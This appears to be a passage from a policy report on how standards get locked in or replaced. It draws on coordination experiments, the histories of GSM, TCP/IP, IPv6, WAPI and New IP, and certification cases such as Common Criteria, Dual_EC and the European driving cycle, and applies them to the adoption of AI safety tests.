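Picking one number higher costs $0.10 and brings in $0.20 only if everyone else has gone at least as high, so it is worthwhile if the chance of that is above one half. In a group of 16 whose members choose independently, each of the other 15 must be more than 95% likely to go at least as high. The threshold is 79% in a group of four and 50% in a pair. Van Huyck and colleagues found that pairs who stayed together reached the best outcome, while people who met a new partner each round did not. When they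 removed the cost of picking too high a number, groups quickly moved to higher numbers, but they moved back down once the cost returned.

In a later version by the same team, payoffs depended on the group's median choice instead of its lowest. Groups of nine had trouble moving away from their first-round median, and neither slid to the lowest choice nor climbed to the highest. This is probably the clearest path dependence in any of these experiments, because a chance result in the first round shaped the rest of the session.

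Devetag and Ortmann still conclude that coordination failure is likely to be the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. Groups coordinated better when they had more rounds, smaller steps between options or a smaller penalty for aiming too high.

Groups can also recover from a poor outcome. In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2006) set up simulated companies where pay depended on the least hard-working employee, as in the game above. The reward for coordinating was low at first, and most groups did poorly. Raising the reward improved their results, but large increases worked no better than small ones. Once groups had improved, cutting the reward again did little harm.

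This is more encouraging than Arthur's model, in which the subsidy needed to displace a standard grows with every new adopter. If small increases work as well as large ones, the increase probably serves more as a public signal that now is the time to move than as compensation. A government that wanted AI laboratories to change to a better safety test might then need to offer only a modest payment for a limited time. However, the groups in the experiments had very little invested in their old habits, while AI laboratories would have to pay to rebuild software.

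### Leaving a harmful convention

A safety test that is a good choice when people adopt it may later become a bad one. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied this kind of change in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*. They divided 1,020 students into 54 societies, mostly of 20 people. In each period, a computer paired people at random, and each person chose blue or green. At first everybody earned more from blue. Their preferences then switched to green at random times, until everybody would have been better off if the whole society had moved to green.

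When two people chose different colours, each paid a penalty that grew with the number of people in the society who had chosen the other colour, so the first to leave blue paid the most. If b is the benefit of choosing one's preferred colour and p is the largest possible penalty, the tipping threshold is 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p. Once that share of the society has switched, switching benefits even people who think their choice influences nobody. The threshold is 43% when the largest possible penalty is about seven times the benefit, and 30% when it is 2.5 times the benefit.

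Some people will move earlier because they expect to speed up the change. Someone who expects to bring it forward by two rounds replaces b with 3b in the formula. When the tipping threshold is 43%, this person waits until 29% of the others have moved. When it is 30%, the result is below zero, which means that they will go first. A fairly small difference in the threshold can thus decide whether anybody starts. The team predicted that societies would change below about 35% and stay put above it, and this was right for 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows here:

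| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on which colour people prefer | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller societies | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for the earliest movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
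| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The poll result is the most striking in the table because the poll left everyone's payoffs unchanged and only showed people that others wanted to leave too. Faster feedback reduced the number of attempts to leave, probably because would-be leaders soon saw that most people had stayed with blue. When members controlled the penalty, they raised it over time, apparently to avoid the costs of a transition. A standards committee could do much the same by adding requirements that make it more expensive to depart from the common test, even if every member acted in good faith.

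### Why some groups move and others do not

The size of the gain explains little about whether groups switch to a better option. Hossain and Morgan's groups switched to raise their payoff from 7 points to 9, while Van Huyck and colleagues' groups failed to make a change that would have nearly doubled their earnings. The number of other people who must switch before an individual benefits from switching seems to matter more. Keser, Suleymanova and Wey (2012), in *Technology adoption in markets with network effects*, call this threshold a technology's critical mass, meaning the smallest share of users that makes it the best choice for the remaining users. In their game, everyone earns most if all choose technology B, but the technology with the lower critical mass is the less risky choice. Participants responded to both earnings and risk.

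In Hossain and Morgan's game, one player willing to move first could start a switch to the better platform. If a seller moved there, a buyer who followed earned 7 points, against 2 for staying. In the lowest-number game, a single person who keeps choosing a low number holds down everyone's payoff.

Switching to a new standard still requires someone to go first. Heggedal, Helland and Joslin (2016), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, tested Farrell and Saloner's 1985 model of sequential switching in 1,913 two-player games. Each player privately learned how much they valued a new platform, on a scale from 0 to 10. Each got 7 if both stayed on the old platform. A player who valued the new one at 8 got 10 if both moved. If that player moved alone, they got 8 in one treatment and 4 in the other.

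The model predicts that players with high valuations should lead in both treatments, but they led 92% of the time when moving alone was safe and 71% when it was not. Players who valued the new platform enough to follow, but not enough to lead, followed about 90% of the time. Farrell and Saloner's chain of adopters therefore seems most likely to fail when someone has to move first.

Players coordinate much better when they can communicate before choosing. In a two-player experiment that Devetag and Ortmann describe, each player could take a safe 800 points or try for 1,000, and got nothing if they tried alone. Pairs often failed to coordinate without communication, and still failed fairly often when only one player could send a message. When both could, the failures disappeared. Heggedal and colleagues also let 20 subjects exchange non-binding messages before choosing. Among pairs who preferred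 the same platform, earnings rose from 89% to 95% of the maximum. The team also calculated that subsidies raised players' earnings by less than the subsidies cost.

### When nobody can see which test is better

Most of these participants could see from a payoff table which option was better for them, but a laboratory or regulator choosing between two AI safety tests has no such table. Heggedal and colleagues point to an experiment by Brindisi, Çelen and Hyndman (2014) in which players had only private hints about the payoffs, and one player's move had much less influence on the other. An early adopter of a poor safety test might therefore attract fewer imitators than the models suggest, but a government that abandoned a poor test might also find that nobody followed.

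Heggedal and Helland found that players tended to repeat whatever had paid well before, with little sign of more sophisticated reasoning. A developer quickly finds out what a safety test costs and whether its model passed, but may not find out for years, if ever, that the test missed something dangerous. Developers who learn the same way as the players would therefore favour tests that are cheap and easy to pass.

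Ballard and Boosey, in *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, model players who cannot be sure from their results whether they have chosen compatible platforms. Players keep their platforms as long as they are optimistic enough. Users of an outdated safety test could stay optimistic for a long time, since serious accidents may be rare even if the test is bad.

The experiments also leave out the public, since groups moved to the better option because they themselves would earn more. If a test were better for the public but more expensive for developers, developers would see it as the worse platform, and Hossain and Morgan's result would predict that they leave it.

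Unlike most of the students, governments can talk before they choose. The design of their agreement could matter as much as the number of governments involved. Suppose developers can drop an old test only when twelve governments have all accepted a new one. With the payoffs of the lowest-number game, a government should accept the new test only if each of the other eleven is at least 94% likely to accept it. If three governments can start on their own and let the rest join later, each of the three should accept if each of the other two is at least 71% likely to.

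A standards body could also run a poll like Andreoni and colleagues' very cheaply, asking its members every year whether they would give up the current test if the others did too. The members would need some evidence, which they could get by running the current test and its main rival on the same models.

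## The historical record of telecom and internet standards

The students in those experiments could change platforms at no cost. Telephone companies and internet providers had to rebuild networks to change standards, so their history is a better guide to the effect of switching costs. But unlike the experiments, these contests can't be rerun with the other side ahead.

### GSM in Europe and the open contest in the United States

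In the early 1980s, European countries had nine competing analogue mobile phone standards, and a phone from one country often didn't work in the next. In 1982, CEPT, the conference of European postal and telephone administrations, set up a working group to design a common digital system. The system was called GSM, after the group's French name, Groupe Spécial Mobile.

The members all wanted a common system but disagreed about which one. According to Selian's *3G Mobile Licensing Policy*, a case study written at the ITU, France and Germany favoured a wide-band radio design in which their manufacturers Alcatel and SEL had invested, while the Scandinavian countries favoured the narrow-band design of Ericsson and Nokia. At a meeting in Madeira in February 1987, the Scandinavians persuaded Italy, the UK and a few smaller states, but CEPT required unanimity, and France and Germany vetoed the decision.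 National governments had to strike the final bargain, and the narrow-band design prevailed.

In September 1987, operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum committing them to introduce GSM by 1991. A European directive required member states to reserve the same radio frequencies for it. But nobody had set up a process for approving handsets, and testing them took nearly a year. Commercial service began in 1992, and within seven years GSM had over 50 million subscribers in Europe. Fixed telephone networks had needed almost 50 years to reach that number worldwide.

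In the United States, by contrast, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) let companies that bought frequencies for digital phones choose from four standards (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003, *Standards in wireless telephone networks*). It had required a single analogue standard in the early 1980s. The digital auctions began in December 1994, and by the time the first one ended in March 1995, every European country had at least one GSM operator.

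GSM benefited from two of the forces in the economic models. Travellers gained when more countries adopted it, which is a network effect, and larger production runs made handsets cheaper. By December 2000, GSM had 440 million of the world's 637 million digital subscribers, or 69%. CDMA, a rival that the American company Qualcomm introduced in the mid-1990s, had 82 million.

CDMA was probably the better radio technology. Selian reports that the industry recognised it as superior, and that it could carry more than three times as many calls as TDMA, the technique GSM uses. But CDMA phones were not on sale in 1987, so Europe's choice was hardly the kind of avoidable mistake that Liebowitz and Margolis would count as a failure.

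CDMA survived GSM's head start, though Arthur's model would lead one to expect otherwise. Gandal and colleagues explain convincingly that the American networks were interconnected, so a CDMA customer could call any GSM customer, and people who rarely travelled had little reason to care which technology their friends used. Cabral and Kretschmer, in *Standards battles and public policy*, point out that both of the main third-generation standards were based on CDMA, so Europe ended up building on a technology that had proved itself where regulators had left the choice open.

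Economists disagree about how much the single standard helped. Koski and Kretschmer (2005), in *Entry, Standards and Competition*, compared up to 32 industrialised countries between 1991 and 2000. Countries that required one standard started digital service earlier and took it up faster, but their operators competed less aggressively on price. The take-up result is statistically clear only after correcting for countries' different launch dates. Gruber and Verboven (2001), in *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation*, used data from 1981 to 1997 and found that a single standard considerably accelerated the spread of analogue phones, but not of digital ones. Agreeing early probably did bring gains, though Cabral and Kretschmer say that Europe's early advantages in take-up and roaming later faded.

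In *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation*, Cabral and Salant (2009) model two firms that can either share a standard or develop their own. If they share, any improvement that one firm pays for also benefits its rival, so both spend less on research. The firms may therefore prefer separate standards even though sharing would raise their immediate profits, and under some conditions separate standards also leave consumers better off.

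Europe tried to repeat GSM's success with third-generation mobile networks. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute that had taken over GSM in 1989, approved a standard called WCDMA in 1999, well before any technology was available. The European Union wanted services running by the end of 2002, but no operator in its member countries met that date with WCDMA. In January 2003, according to Gandal and colleagues, WCDMA had 160,000 subscribers worldwide, while its rival CDMA2000 had almost 32 million. WCDMA eventually overtook CDMA2000, so committing early delayed the standard's adoption but did not prevent it.

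### OSI and TCP/IP

The internet runs on TCP/IP, a family of protocols that began to spread without approval from any formal international body. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) recounts the history of the official alternative, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a comprehensive set of network standards that ISO and its partners began planning in the late 1970s.

OSI had most of the official support. Almost every government opposed the internet as a non-standard American technology, according to the Internet Hall of Fame (2015), and most European governments refused to fund research on it. Many American companies also preferred OSI. In September 1986, according to History of Computer Communications, 19 US government organisations began work on GOSIP, a government version of OSI that would guide federal purchasing. By August 1990, federal agencies had to buy products that complied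 with it.

The mandate failed. One reason, according to a history quoted by Purvy (2022) in *GOSIP & compliance*, is that the rule covered only what agencies bought, and many network administrators kept running TCP/IP, which they knew and could easily get. Another participant in *GOSIP & compliance*, a mailing-list discussion among people who remember the period, recalls that OSI products were not available off the shelf and that the government hoped its purchasing money would bring them to market, though he advises readers to take his memory "with large grain of salt".

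In Katz and Shapiro's model, expectations decide which standard wins, but OSI lost even though official expectations favoured it. A trade report of the time, *GOSIP*, predicted that OSI would eventually replace TCP/IP, though it noted that TCP/IP had a massive installed base, especially in the federal government. Administrators needed protocols they could already use, and while the committees were finishing OSI, more networks adopted TCP/IP, which made it more useful to those that joined later. TCP/IP also came free with a version of the Unix operating system popular in universities, and its specifications were free online, whereas ISO sold printed standards at high prices, as PC Gamer's *The internet as we know it emerged out of the protocol wars* notes.

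Whether TCP/IP or OSI was the better technology depends on whether one judges a design or a working product. The trade report criticized TCP/IP as static and limited, and praised OSI as a high-performance system that engineers could extend. OSI's critics found it complicated and hard to implement. The comparison was not quite fair, because TCP/IP's faults were visible in daily use and many of OSI's had yet to appear. Backing OSI took years of committee work and led European governments to turn down some internet research, though the total loss is hard to quantify.

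GSM also had government backing. European regulators tied their licences to it, so an operator that wanted the frequencies had to run GSM. An American agency, by contrast, could comply with GOSIP without changing its network. A rule requiring AI developers to buy or run a particular safety test could fail as GOSIP did if developers remained free to base their decisions on something else.

### From IPv4 to IPv6

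TCP/IP's victory left the world with IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol that most networks adopted in the 1980s. IPv4 allows about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than one per person. In 1998 the IETF ratified a successor, IPv6, with 2^128 addresses, more than anyone is likely to need. Network World's *IPv6 may briefly have accounted for more than half of internet traffic* (2026) reports that IPv6's share of the traffic Google sees did not reach 5% until 2014 and briefly reached 50.1% on 28 March 2026, 28 years after ratification.

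Other measurements are lower. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), from APNIC, the organisation that hands out internet addresses in the Asia Pacific region, puts worldwide capability at 42%, weighting each country's result by its number of internet users. *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6* (Bush, 2026), a message to African network operators, objects that Google's figure mostly reflects people watching YouTube, and cites a large exchange in Seattle where networks swap traffic. Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6* reports a higher figure, but uses APNIC's data for Brazil alone.

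| What the figure measures | Date | IPv6 share |
|---|---|---|
| Google's users, worldwide | 28 March 2026 | 50.1% |
| Users able to connect, worldwide, weighted by population | April 2026 | 42% |
| Traffic at the Seattle exchange | April 2026 | About 10% |
| Users in Brazil | 28 October 2026 | 60% |

The Seattle figure probably understates the change. Large content companies have moved to IPv6, and they deliver much of their traffic from copies stored close to users, so that traffic does not pass through an exchange.

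IPv6 adoption has been slow because IPv4 and IPv6 devices cannot communicate directly, and engineers failed to design a successor that worked with unmodified IPv4 devices. A provider that adopts IPv6 therefore has to keep IPv4 running to reach everyone else, and pays for both. Established providers had already invested heavily in IPv4, and they worked around the shortage of addresses with network address translation, which lets many devices share one address. New companies had no old network to protect, and some, such as the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, built on IPv6 from the start.

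The slow move to IPv6 looks like the excess inertia that Farrell and Saloner described, but APNIC firmly rejects the claim that IPv6 has failed. In its view, providers made sensible decisions about when to replace equipment that still worked. Each provider's decision could be sensible even if running two protocols, with layers of translation between them, costs the internet as a whole too much. Nobody disputes that IPv6 solves the address shortage, so flaws in IPv6 can't explain most of the delay.

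The rest of the transition may also be slow. APNIC's *IPv6 capability reaches 50% in the Asia Pacific region* (2025) puts worldwide IPv6 capability at around 40% in April 2025. If the share keeps rising by only two points a year, it will take another 24 years to reach 90%. A reader's comment on APNIC's 2026 article fits a faster linear trend of ten points every three years since 2018. At that rate, it would take about 14 years.

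Converters are one remedy for lock-in, but they can also prolong it. Translation between IPv4 and IPv6 reduced the disadvantages of moving to IPv6 early, but it also made it easier to stay on IPv4. Similarly, a table for converting old AI test scores into new ones could help early adopters of a better test compare their results with everyone else's, while allowing everyone else to put off changing.

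A few large organisations can speed up the adoption of a new standard. More than half of the website hosts in one set of measurements now offer IPv6, but CircleID's *IPv6 Growth Remains Concentrated Among Major Infrastructure Providers* attributes much of this to a small number of hosting and cloud companies, which can switch it on for many customers at once. If most AI developers ran their safety tests through a few shared software frameworks or testing firms, the organisations running them could probably switch many developers to a new test at once.

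### WAPI and Wi-Fi security

China's attempt to replace a Wi-Fi standard is closer to AI safety, because the dispute was about security. The IEEE, the engineers' association that writes Wi-Fi standards, approved a security standard called 802.11i in 2004, as IT World Canada reports. China had its own standard, WAPI, and planned to make foreign companies license it. They would have had to work with one of 11 Chinese firms, according to slides by Ellinger (2006). The US State Department objected, and China postponed the plan and later dropped it. China wanted to rely less on foreign technology and give its companies an advantage, according to the Mail & Guardian's *China complains after encryption system rejected* (2006).

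China then sought international approval. The dispute went to SC 6, a sister committee of SC 42 under ISO and IEC's joint committee, in November 2004. Attempts to merge the two standards failed. Chinese regulators walked out of a meeting in Germany in February 2005, and WAPI's backers refused anything short of full approval, according to an IEEE document that Tech Monitor describes. The IEEE was a party to the dispute.

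ISO members voted on both proposals in parallel in a fast-track ballot that closed in March 2006. InformationWeek reports that 86% supported 802.11i and 22% supported WAPI. CERNET, the Chinese education and research network, reports 24 votes for 802.11i and 8 for WAPI. ISO published 802.11i that July.

The Chinese standards group demanded an investigation. It accused Intel and the IEEE of leading a "conspiracy" and said it had 49 pieces of evidence that the IEEE had misled voters, according to InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat*. China kept WAPI for domestic use, and 22 companies, including Lenovo and Huawei, formed an alliance to promote it.

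802.11i had the advantage of being well established, and WAPI could not work with it. Fierce Network's *802.11i gets favorable vote from ISO* also attributes the result to most members' trust in the IEEE and to the closed process in which China had developed WAPI. It is less clear whether 802.11i was also more secure. The Chinese group said that 802.11i had hundreds of loopholes and that WAPI was safer. A closed process makes such a claim hard for outsiders to check, so even members who cared only about security could have had good reason to vote against WAPI. WAPI's backers lost the most, since they spent nearly two years on an international campaign and were left with a largely domestic standard.

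An AI safety test with secret tasks would raise a similar difficulty. Secrecy keeps the tasks out of training data, but it also means asking other countries to accept a test they cannot fully inspect.

### New IP

In September 2019, Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to begin work on a new protocol system for the internet (Internet Society, 2020). Huawei called it New IP. In January 2020, the company presented further proposals to an ITU group studying the networks of 2030. The group's chair was a chief scientist at Futurewei, a research arm of Huawei, according to the Indian Defence Review. Huawei argued that existing protocols could not provide the bandwidth, response speed and guaranteed service that holographic calls and autonomous vehicles would need.

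The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the internet's open development, warned that the proposed new protocol system would probably produce several networks that could not work together. ETNO, the association of European telecom operators, objected that nobody had shown it was needed and that the ITU would duplicate the IETF's work. In July 2020, the proposal's backers renamed it Future Vertical Communications Networks (Badran, 2022, *Internet Evolution Approaches*). That December, two ITU study groups declined to take up the work and stopped discussing it until at least March 2022. Parts of it kept reappearing in other study groups, according to a summary in NANOG's *Proposals at ITU-T for Internet Evolution Raise Serious Concerns; According to ISOC*.

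Nobody can say whether New IP would have been better, because it was never put into use. Its opponents had reasonable objections, but satisfied users would also reject an untried successor if they were locked in. The experience with IPv6 favours the opponents, because that transition had a far clearer purpose and was still less than half complete after more than two decades. A second replacement would have needed an enormous advantage to be worth the trouble. The failed proposal took up little besides delegates' time.

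The choice of forum also mattered, as Lerner and Tirole's model would suggest. Much of the opposition was to moving the work from the IETF, which is open to any engineer, to the ITU, whose members include governments. CnTechPost's *Why did Huawei's 'New IP' encounter new problems?* (2020) reports that Bilel Jamoussi, an ITU official, said the ITU was not responsible for judging New IP's privacy risks. A body that takes this view of its job could approve a technically sound AI test without asking whether the test makes anyone safer.

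### Formal approval, use and timing

Approval by a standards body was neither necessary nor sufficient for a standard to succeed. TCP/IP spread without it, and OSI faded despite having it. The Wi-Fi ballot confirmed a standard that already dominated the market. GSM is the best evidence that formal agreement helps, but its backers could also offer scarce radio frequencies and a large shared market. The nearest equivalent for an AI test would be a law that made access to customers depend on the test.

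These contests are famous partly because they were dramatic, so they cannot show how often formal standards succeed, but they do show that the timing of a decision can matter as much as the choice. Cabral and Kretschmer examine timing by adding a policymaker to Arthur's model. The policymaker knows that one of two standards is better but not which, and can steer a limited number of adopters at a single point in time.

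If the policymaker cares only about future adopters, the best plan is to wait until the leading standard is about to lock in and then cancel half its lead. In the example with two hacking tests, where a test locked in once it led by more than 4 users, the policymaker would wait until A led by 4 and then steer the next 2 adopters to B. This does little harm if A is better, since A will probably win anyway, and it gives B another chance if A was merely lucky. A policymaker who cares only about present users should support the leader immediately.

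Cabral and Kretschmer link this choice to how long a technology is likely to last. Patience made sense for colour television, which would be around for decades, but digital audio tape had a short future, so it made more sense to look after its existing users. By that reasoning, governments should quickly agree on whichever hacking test is most popular now, because it will soon be obsolete. The argument works for tape because the standard disappears along with the product, but it would fail for a test that stayed in law after it became obsolete. A government that chooses a test quickly should therefore also give it an expiry date.

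### How far safety tests resemble telephone standards

The most serious objection to learning from these cases is that their users wanted to connect. An administrator who installed TCP/IP could exchange data with other networks that same day, whereas a developer who adopts a stricter safety test pays more and may get an unwelcome result. As with pollution standards, somebody usually has to push for adoption. That pressure can come from governments or, in some industries, from a few dominant buyers who can demand certificates from all their suppliers. Roberts and Ziosi think pressure from buyers will work less well for AI because so many different kinds of business use the same models.

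If they are right, pressure to adopt a test will have to come mainly from law, and the failure of GOSIP may be a poor guide to what would happen to a legally required AI test. Administrators resisted GOSIP because they needed a rival standard for their work. Few developers would be as attached to an alternative safety test, and most would probably run whatever test the law required, even a bad one if it was cheap. Without a private benefit from a better test, few users would press for one, so lock-in would also be harder to escape once a government had caused it.

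Developers can also run several tests on one model, much as a network can run IPv4 and IPv6 together. That makes it easier to introduce a new test, but the history of IPv6 shows that running both can become permanent. The old test would keep using staff and computing time, and companies would have an incentive to publicise whichever result looked better.

American phone networks used different standards, but interconnection gave callers most of the benefits of a common one. Governments could similarly get most of the benefits of a single test by recognizing each other's tests, which would also leave room for a later test to prove itself, as CDMA did. The comparison is imperfect, because a model that passes one hacking test may well fail another, whereas a call from a CDMA phone reaches a GSM phone intact. Governments would need evidence that the tests catch roughly the same dangers before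 treating them as interchangeable.

People notice at once when two phones fail to connect, but a flaw in a safety measure can stay hidden, as one did in GSM. Its early data service, GPRS, used a cipher called GEA-1 that should have offered 64-bit security. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* showed that an attacker could break it in about 2^40 steps, some 17 million times fewer than 2^64, and concluded that the designers had weakened it on purpose. ETSI prohibited GEA-1 in phones in 2013, but *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2* reported that modern phones still supported it. The phones made calls and sent data normally, so their owners had no reason to complain. The industry added a test to check that phones had GEA-1 switched off only after researchers disclosed the weakness.

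## The historical record of standardised tests: security certification, random numbers and car emissions

Phone owners could not have noticed GEA-1's weakness themselves, and most people who buy security products couldn't spot a flaw in them either. They rely on certificates from laboratories that have examined the product. Governments likewise rely on standard tests to learn how much a car pollutes. These security and emissions tests resemble AI safety tests more closely than any phone or internet standard does, because they exist to inform people who can't check for themselves.

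### Common Criteria

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems. The vendor first writes a document called a security target, which sets out the threats the product should withstand and how it withstands them. A licensed laboratory checks the product and the vendor's records against this document. A national certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

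The evaluation assurance level, from EAL 1 to EAL 7, determines how closely the laboratory examines a product. A higher level requires more evidence about the product's design, development and testing, but it does not mean that the product has stronger defences.

A Spanish certification report in the sec-certs collection covers a Panda Security product that records how other applications behave and classifies them. Applus Laboratories evaluated it at EAL 2, with an extra component on how the vendor fixes flaws, and finished in March 2018. Every component received a "PASS", so the evaluation as a whole did too. Panda sponsored the evaluation. The report lists no protection profile (a shared set of requirements for one type of product), so Panda's own security target defined what the product had to do.

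Critics have long complained that this kind of evaluation tests paperwork. A laboratory can spend much of its time checking that documents are complete and consistent, and a vendor can do well by writing good documents about a mediocre product. The complaint is slightly exaggerated, since even EAL 2 requires the laboratory to run some tests and try some attacks. A buyer who sees only the "PASS" learns that the laboratory completed the required steps, but very little about how the product compares with its competitors.

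*IEC 15408*, an online encyclopedia article, also lists the concerns that nobody controls how the vendor makes the product after certification and that no permanently staffed body monitors compliance. The same problem would arise if an AI developer passed a safety test in January and gave its model new tools in March.

Despite these complaints, the scheme spread because governments agreed to accept each other's certificates. Under their agreement of May 2000, a vendor could have a product evaluated once, at up to EAL 4, and use the certificate in every member country. The agreement had 26 member nations in 2013, according to *Updates from ICCC Include CCRA Revisions* by Corsec, a certification consultancy. Some members accept certificates without issuing any. Cyprus joined on these terms in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Such a country needs no laboratories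 of its own, and its membership makes certificates more useful to vendors by adding another country that accepts them.

The members later narrowed the range of certificates they recognised. They all backed a new kind of shared profile, the collaborative protection profile, at a meeting in September 2012. Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* gives the aim as "repeatable, comparable, effective evaluation results". Products without such a profile would be recognised only up to EAL 2, and two nations objected to that limit. The revised agreement came into force anyway on 8 September 2014. Certificates issued before then stayed valid, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* by BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency.

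The governments did this without abolishing the standard or persuading any laboratory to abandon it. They had created the network effect by agreement and reduced it the same way. This is encouraging for anyone worried about lock-in, but the change needed a broad consensus and came 14 years after the original agreement.

Individual profiles can change much faster. In a blog post of May 2015, the testing laboratory atsec reported that the American scheme had approved a new profile for network devices and planned to retire the old one on 27 August, less than four months later. The new profile kept most of the old requirements, which must have made the move easier. Still, the example supports the idea that users can depend on a framework for many years while the tests inside it change.

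Open technical communities of vendors, laboratories, member governments and academics write the new profiles, according to Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)*. Vendors therefore help to write the requirements that their own products must meet. They know the products best, but they also have a reason to leave out requirements the products would fail. A shared profile makes results easier to compare, but it does not necessarily make the products safer.

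### Dual_EC, the random-number generator with a possible back door

Encryption software needs random numbers to create secret keys, and an attacker who can predict those numbers can usually read the encrypted messages. Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC) is an algorithm that turns a little true randomness into a long series of random-looking numbers. Laboratories tested and certified products that contained it, and the certification rules help explain why the flawed version survived.

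Dual_EC came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. The generator uses two fixed constants. Whoever chose them could have built in a back door by keeping a secret number that would let them predict all later output from a short sample.

*Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) traces how the Dual_EC algorithm entered an ISO/IEC standard. By 2003, SC 27, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on security techniques, had a draft standard on random-number generation without Dual_EC. Nineteen of the 24 countries that voted approved it. Only the United States objected to the whole document. It supplied a 153-page replacement that was based on an unfinished American standard and included Dual_EC. ISO published a standard containing the algorithm in 2005.

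Bernstein and colleagues call this a "rather blunt takeover". The other countries may not have known whose algorithm they were accepting, because Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* finds that none of the standards named its author.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which now houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was preparing its own standard at the same time. Its staff and outside researchers noticed problems early:

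| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2004 | John Kelsey of NIST asks where one constant came from and learns that the NSA had blocked a safer way to choose it |
| By January 2005 | Two researchers at the company Certicom discover the possible back door |
| March and May 2006 | Academics show that the output is not properly random |
| June 2006 | NIST publishes its standard with Dual_EC in it |
| August 2007 | Two Microsoft researchers demonstrate the possible back door in public |
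| September 2013 | Newspapers report, from leaked documents, that the NSA planted the weakness; NIST soon advises against using Dual_EC |
| December 2013 | SC 27 warns users and starts a review |
| April 2014 | NIST drops Dual_EC from its draft revision |
| June 2015 | NIST publishes the final revision without it |

The United States did not formally withdraw the algorithm until nearly eight years after the public demonstration, and over ten years after the discovery at Certicom. In 2007 NIST had said it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have," the secret numbers. This put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because nobody outside the NSA could have produced such evidence, and the mere possibility of a back door was a good reason not to recommend the algorithm.

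The usual economic explanations for lock-in don't fit Dual_EC well. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. NIST's standard contained three other generators, and a company could switch to one of them without waiting for anyone else. By the end of 2007, academic cryptographers considered Dual_EC dead.

Dual_EC_DRBG was nevertheless in dozens of certified software libraries. It was also the default in BSAFE, a widely used library from RSA Security. The NSA had reportedly paid the company $10 million to make it the default. Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced the constants in several libraries with ones whose secret number they knew. They could then break a connection within three seconds in one version of BSAFE.

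The certification rules made the back door harder to avoid. NIST's standard explained how users could generate their own constants, which would have closed the back door, but advised them not to. Any product that needed certification had to use the original constants. Kelsey (2015) says in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that the option to generate new ones seems never to have been used. Before NIST published the standard, the NSA had argued that existing devices with its constants should be able to get certificates, so even a small installed base influenced the standard.

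Certification did not guarantee that Dual_EC worked. One certified version of OpenSSL, a popular free library, failed its self-test whenever a user selected the algorithm. Bernstein and colleagues reasonably guess that nobody ever used it in that version.

Kelsey blames four things: NIST's reliance on the NSA for expertise it lacked, an editing committee that ignored or played down outside criticism, the wish to keep existing products compliant, and poor record-keeping. In one internal draft, he wrote that he had reached "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from, among others, "the NSA guys". Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* reports that a review by outside experts came to similar conclusions.

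NIST responded by promising to name all co-authors, answer every public comment in public and accept comments on its standards at any time. Kelsey thinks such rules help but are mostly "not enough", and that NIST also needs more in-house cryptographers. This seems right, because the comments NIST received in 2006 were already clear enough, and a better procedure for filing them would not have given anyone the confidence to overrule the NSA.

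A committee on AI testing could easily end up in NIST's position, since much of the expertise on testing the strongest models belongs to the companies that build them. These companies' interest in the result is public, whereas the NSA's was secret, but a committee that cannot run the proposed tests itself will still find it hard to tell good advice from self-serving advice.

It is harder to date Dual_EC's withdrawal from the international standard. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27's *A Cautionary Note on the Use of ISO/IEC 18031:2011* (2013) told users to take note of the concerns and promised to revise the standard "as appropriate", but it did not tell anyone to stop using Dual_EC. Full editions of the standard came out in 2005, 2011 and 2025, though committees can publish corrections in between. The latest edition costs 227 Swiss francs (ISO, 2025). Bernstein and colleagues complain that such prices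 discourage public scrutiny, and researchers looking for flaws in an AI test could face the same obstacle.

### The European driving cycle

In 2009, the European Union set binding limits on the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of new cars. The official figures came from the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), a laboratory test in which a car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on a rolling road. Regulators had last amended it in the 1990s. Because the conditions were fixed, results were repeatable, but manufacturers also knew exactly what to optimise for.

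*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) compared official figures with fuel records from about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The study is part of a series by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. On average, real emissions were 8% higher than official ones for cars from 2001 and 39% higher for cars from 2017.

The next table gives their estimates based on Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers, mostly of private cars, log their fuel use. The last column is worked out from the other two.

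| Year | Official EU average (g/km) | Estimated average on the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

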